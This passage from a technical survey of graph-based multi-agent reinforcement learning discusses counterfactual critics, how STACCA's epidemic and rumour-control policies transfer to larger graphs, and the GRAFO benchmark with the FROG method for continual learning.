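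Replacing the counterfactual signal with the usual shared one, while keeping the full critic, significantly reduced performance in both tasks. All three critics in the earlier comparison used the counterfactual signal, so the two comparisons show that the full critic and the counterfactual signal each help when the other is present. Neither comparison included a simpler critic with the shared signal, so it is unknown whether global attention would help without counterfactuals. It might help less, since the counterfactual method requires the critic to detect the effect of a single agent's action. The method also needs a simulator that can replay a step with one action changed.

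### Other team sizes and other graphs

Fading influence would explain why a value network can work on graphs larger than those it was trained on. If an agent's value depends almost entirely on its k-hop neighbourhood, the training data must include similar neighbourhoods, but not similar whole graphs. This reasoning again requires local rewards, and a policy that behaves the same way on the larger graph.

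Sinha and colleagues tested transfer by taking policies trained on the 50-node tree and running them, without further training, on four kinds of graph with 100 and 1,000 nodes, starting from 25 infected nodes. For comparison, they trained policies that use an ordinary network in place of graph attention. They chose the best of ten training runs for each design.

| Epidemic test | STACCA's policy | Ordinary network |
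|---|---|---|
| 100 nodes: graphs cleared of infection | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 100 nodes: still infected on the hardest graph | 0% | about 20% |
| 1,000 nodes: graphs cleared of infection | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 1,000 nodes: still infected on the hardest graph | 10–15% | about 30% |

On the three 100-node graphs that both policies cleared, the ordinary network's policy took nearly twice as long as STACCA's and used more control. In the rumour task, it informed about as many agents but spent far more on advertising.

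The hardest graph has hubs with many more links than any node in training, and Sinha and colleagues attribute the weaker results to these unfamiliar neighbourhoods. Limits on the available control may also contribute. In the linearised model, a single hub with more than 36 neighbours keeps the spectral radius above 1 even if everyone uses full control, and hubs that large are common in 1,000-node graphs of this kind. Some of the remaining infections could therefore persist under any policy.

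As in the transfer test of the diffusion critic, only the policies ran on the new graphs, so these results are not evidence that the value estimates transfer. STACCA's critic would fail on some larger networks. Like PLATO's critic, it averages over the nodes, so it gives the same value to a 50-node network as to a network made of twenty separate copies of it. If each copy is free of infection 60% of the time, independently of the others, all twenty are free at once only 0.004% of the time, and the bonus for eradication almost disappears. A critic for local rewards would not have this problem.

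Transfer can also fail when influence stays local, if the new graph changes what the agents should do. *Continual Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzi, Hendawy and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAFO, a benchmark in which the graph determines the formation a team must take up. All agents know one agent's target position and have to work out the others from the graph. A graph network learns rules for neighbourhoods, and a rule that suits one formation may be wrong for another. Marzi and colleagues found that standard graph-based policies did not generalise to different graphs and, when trained on a sequence of tasks, forgot much of what they had learned on earlier ones.

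To limit forgetting, FROG freezes the message-passing layers and keeps training only the part that turns node vectors into actions. The frozen layers can't forget because their weights no longer change. Combining FROG with existing continual-learning methods substantially improved performance on several task sequences. But the trainable part can still forget, and it can't recover a distinction between agents that the frozen layers fail to make.
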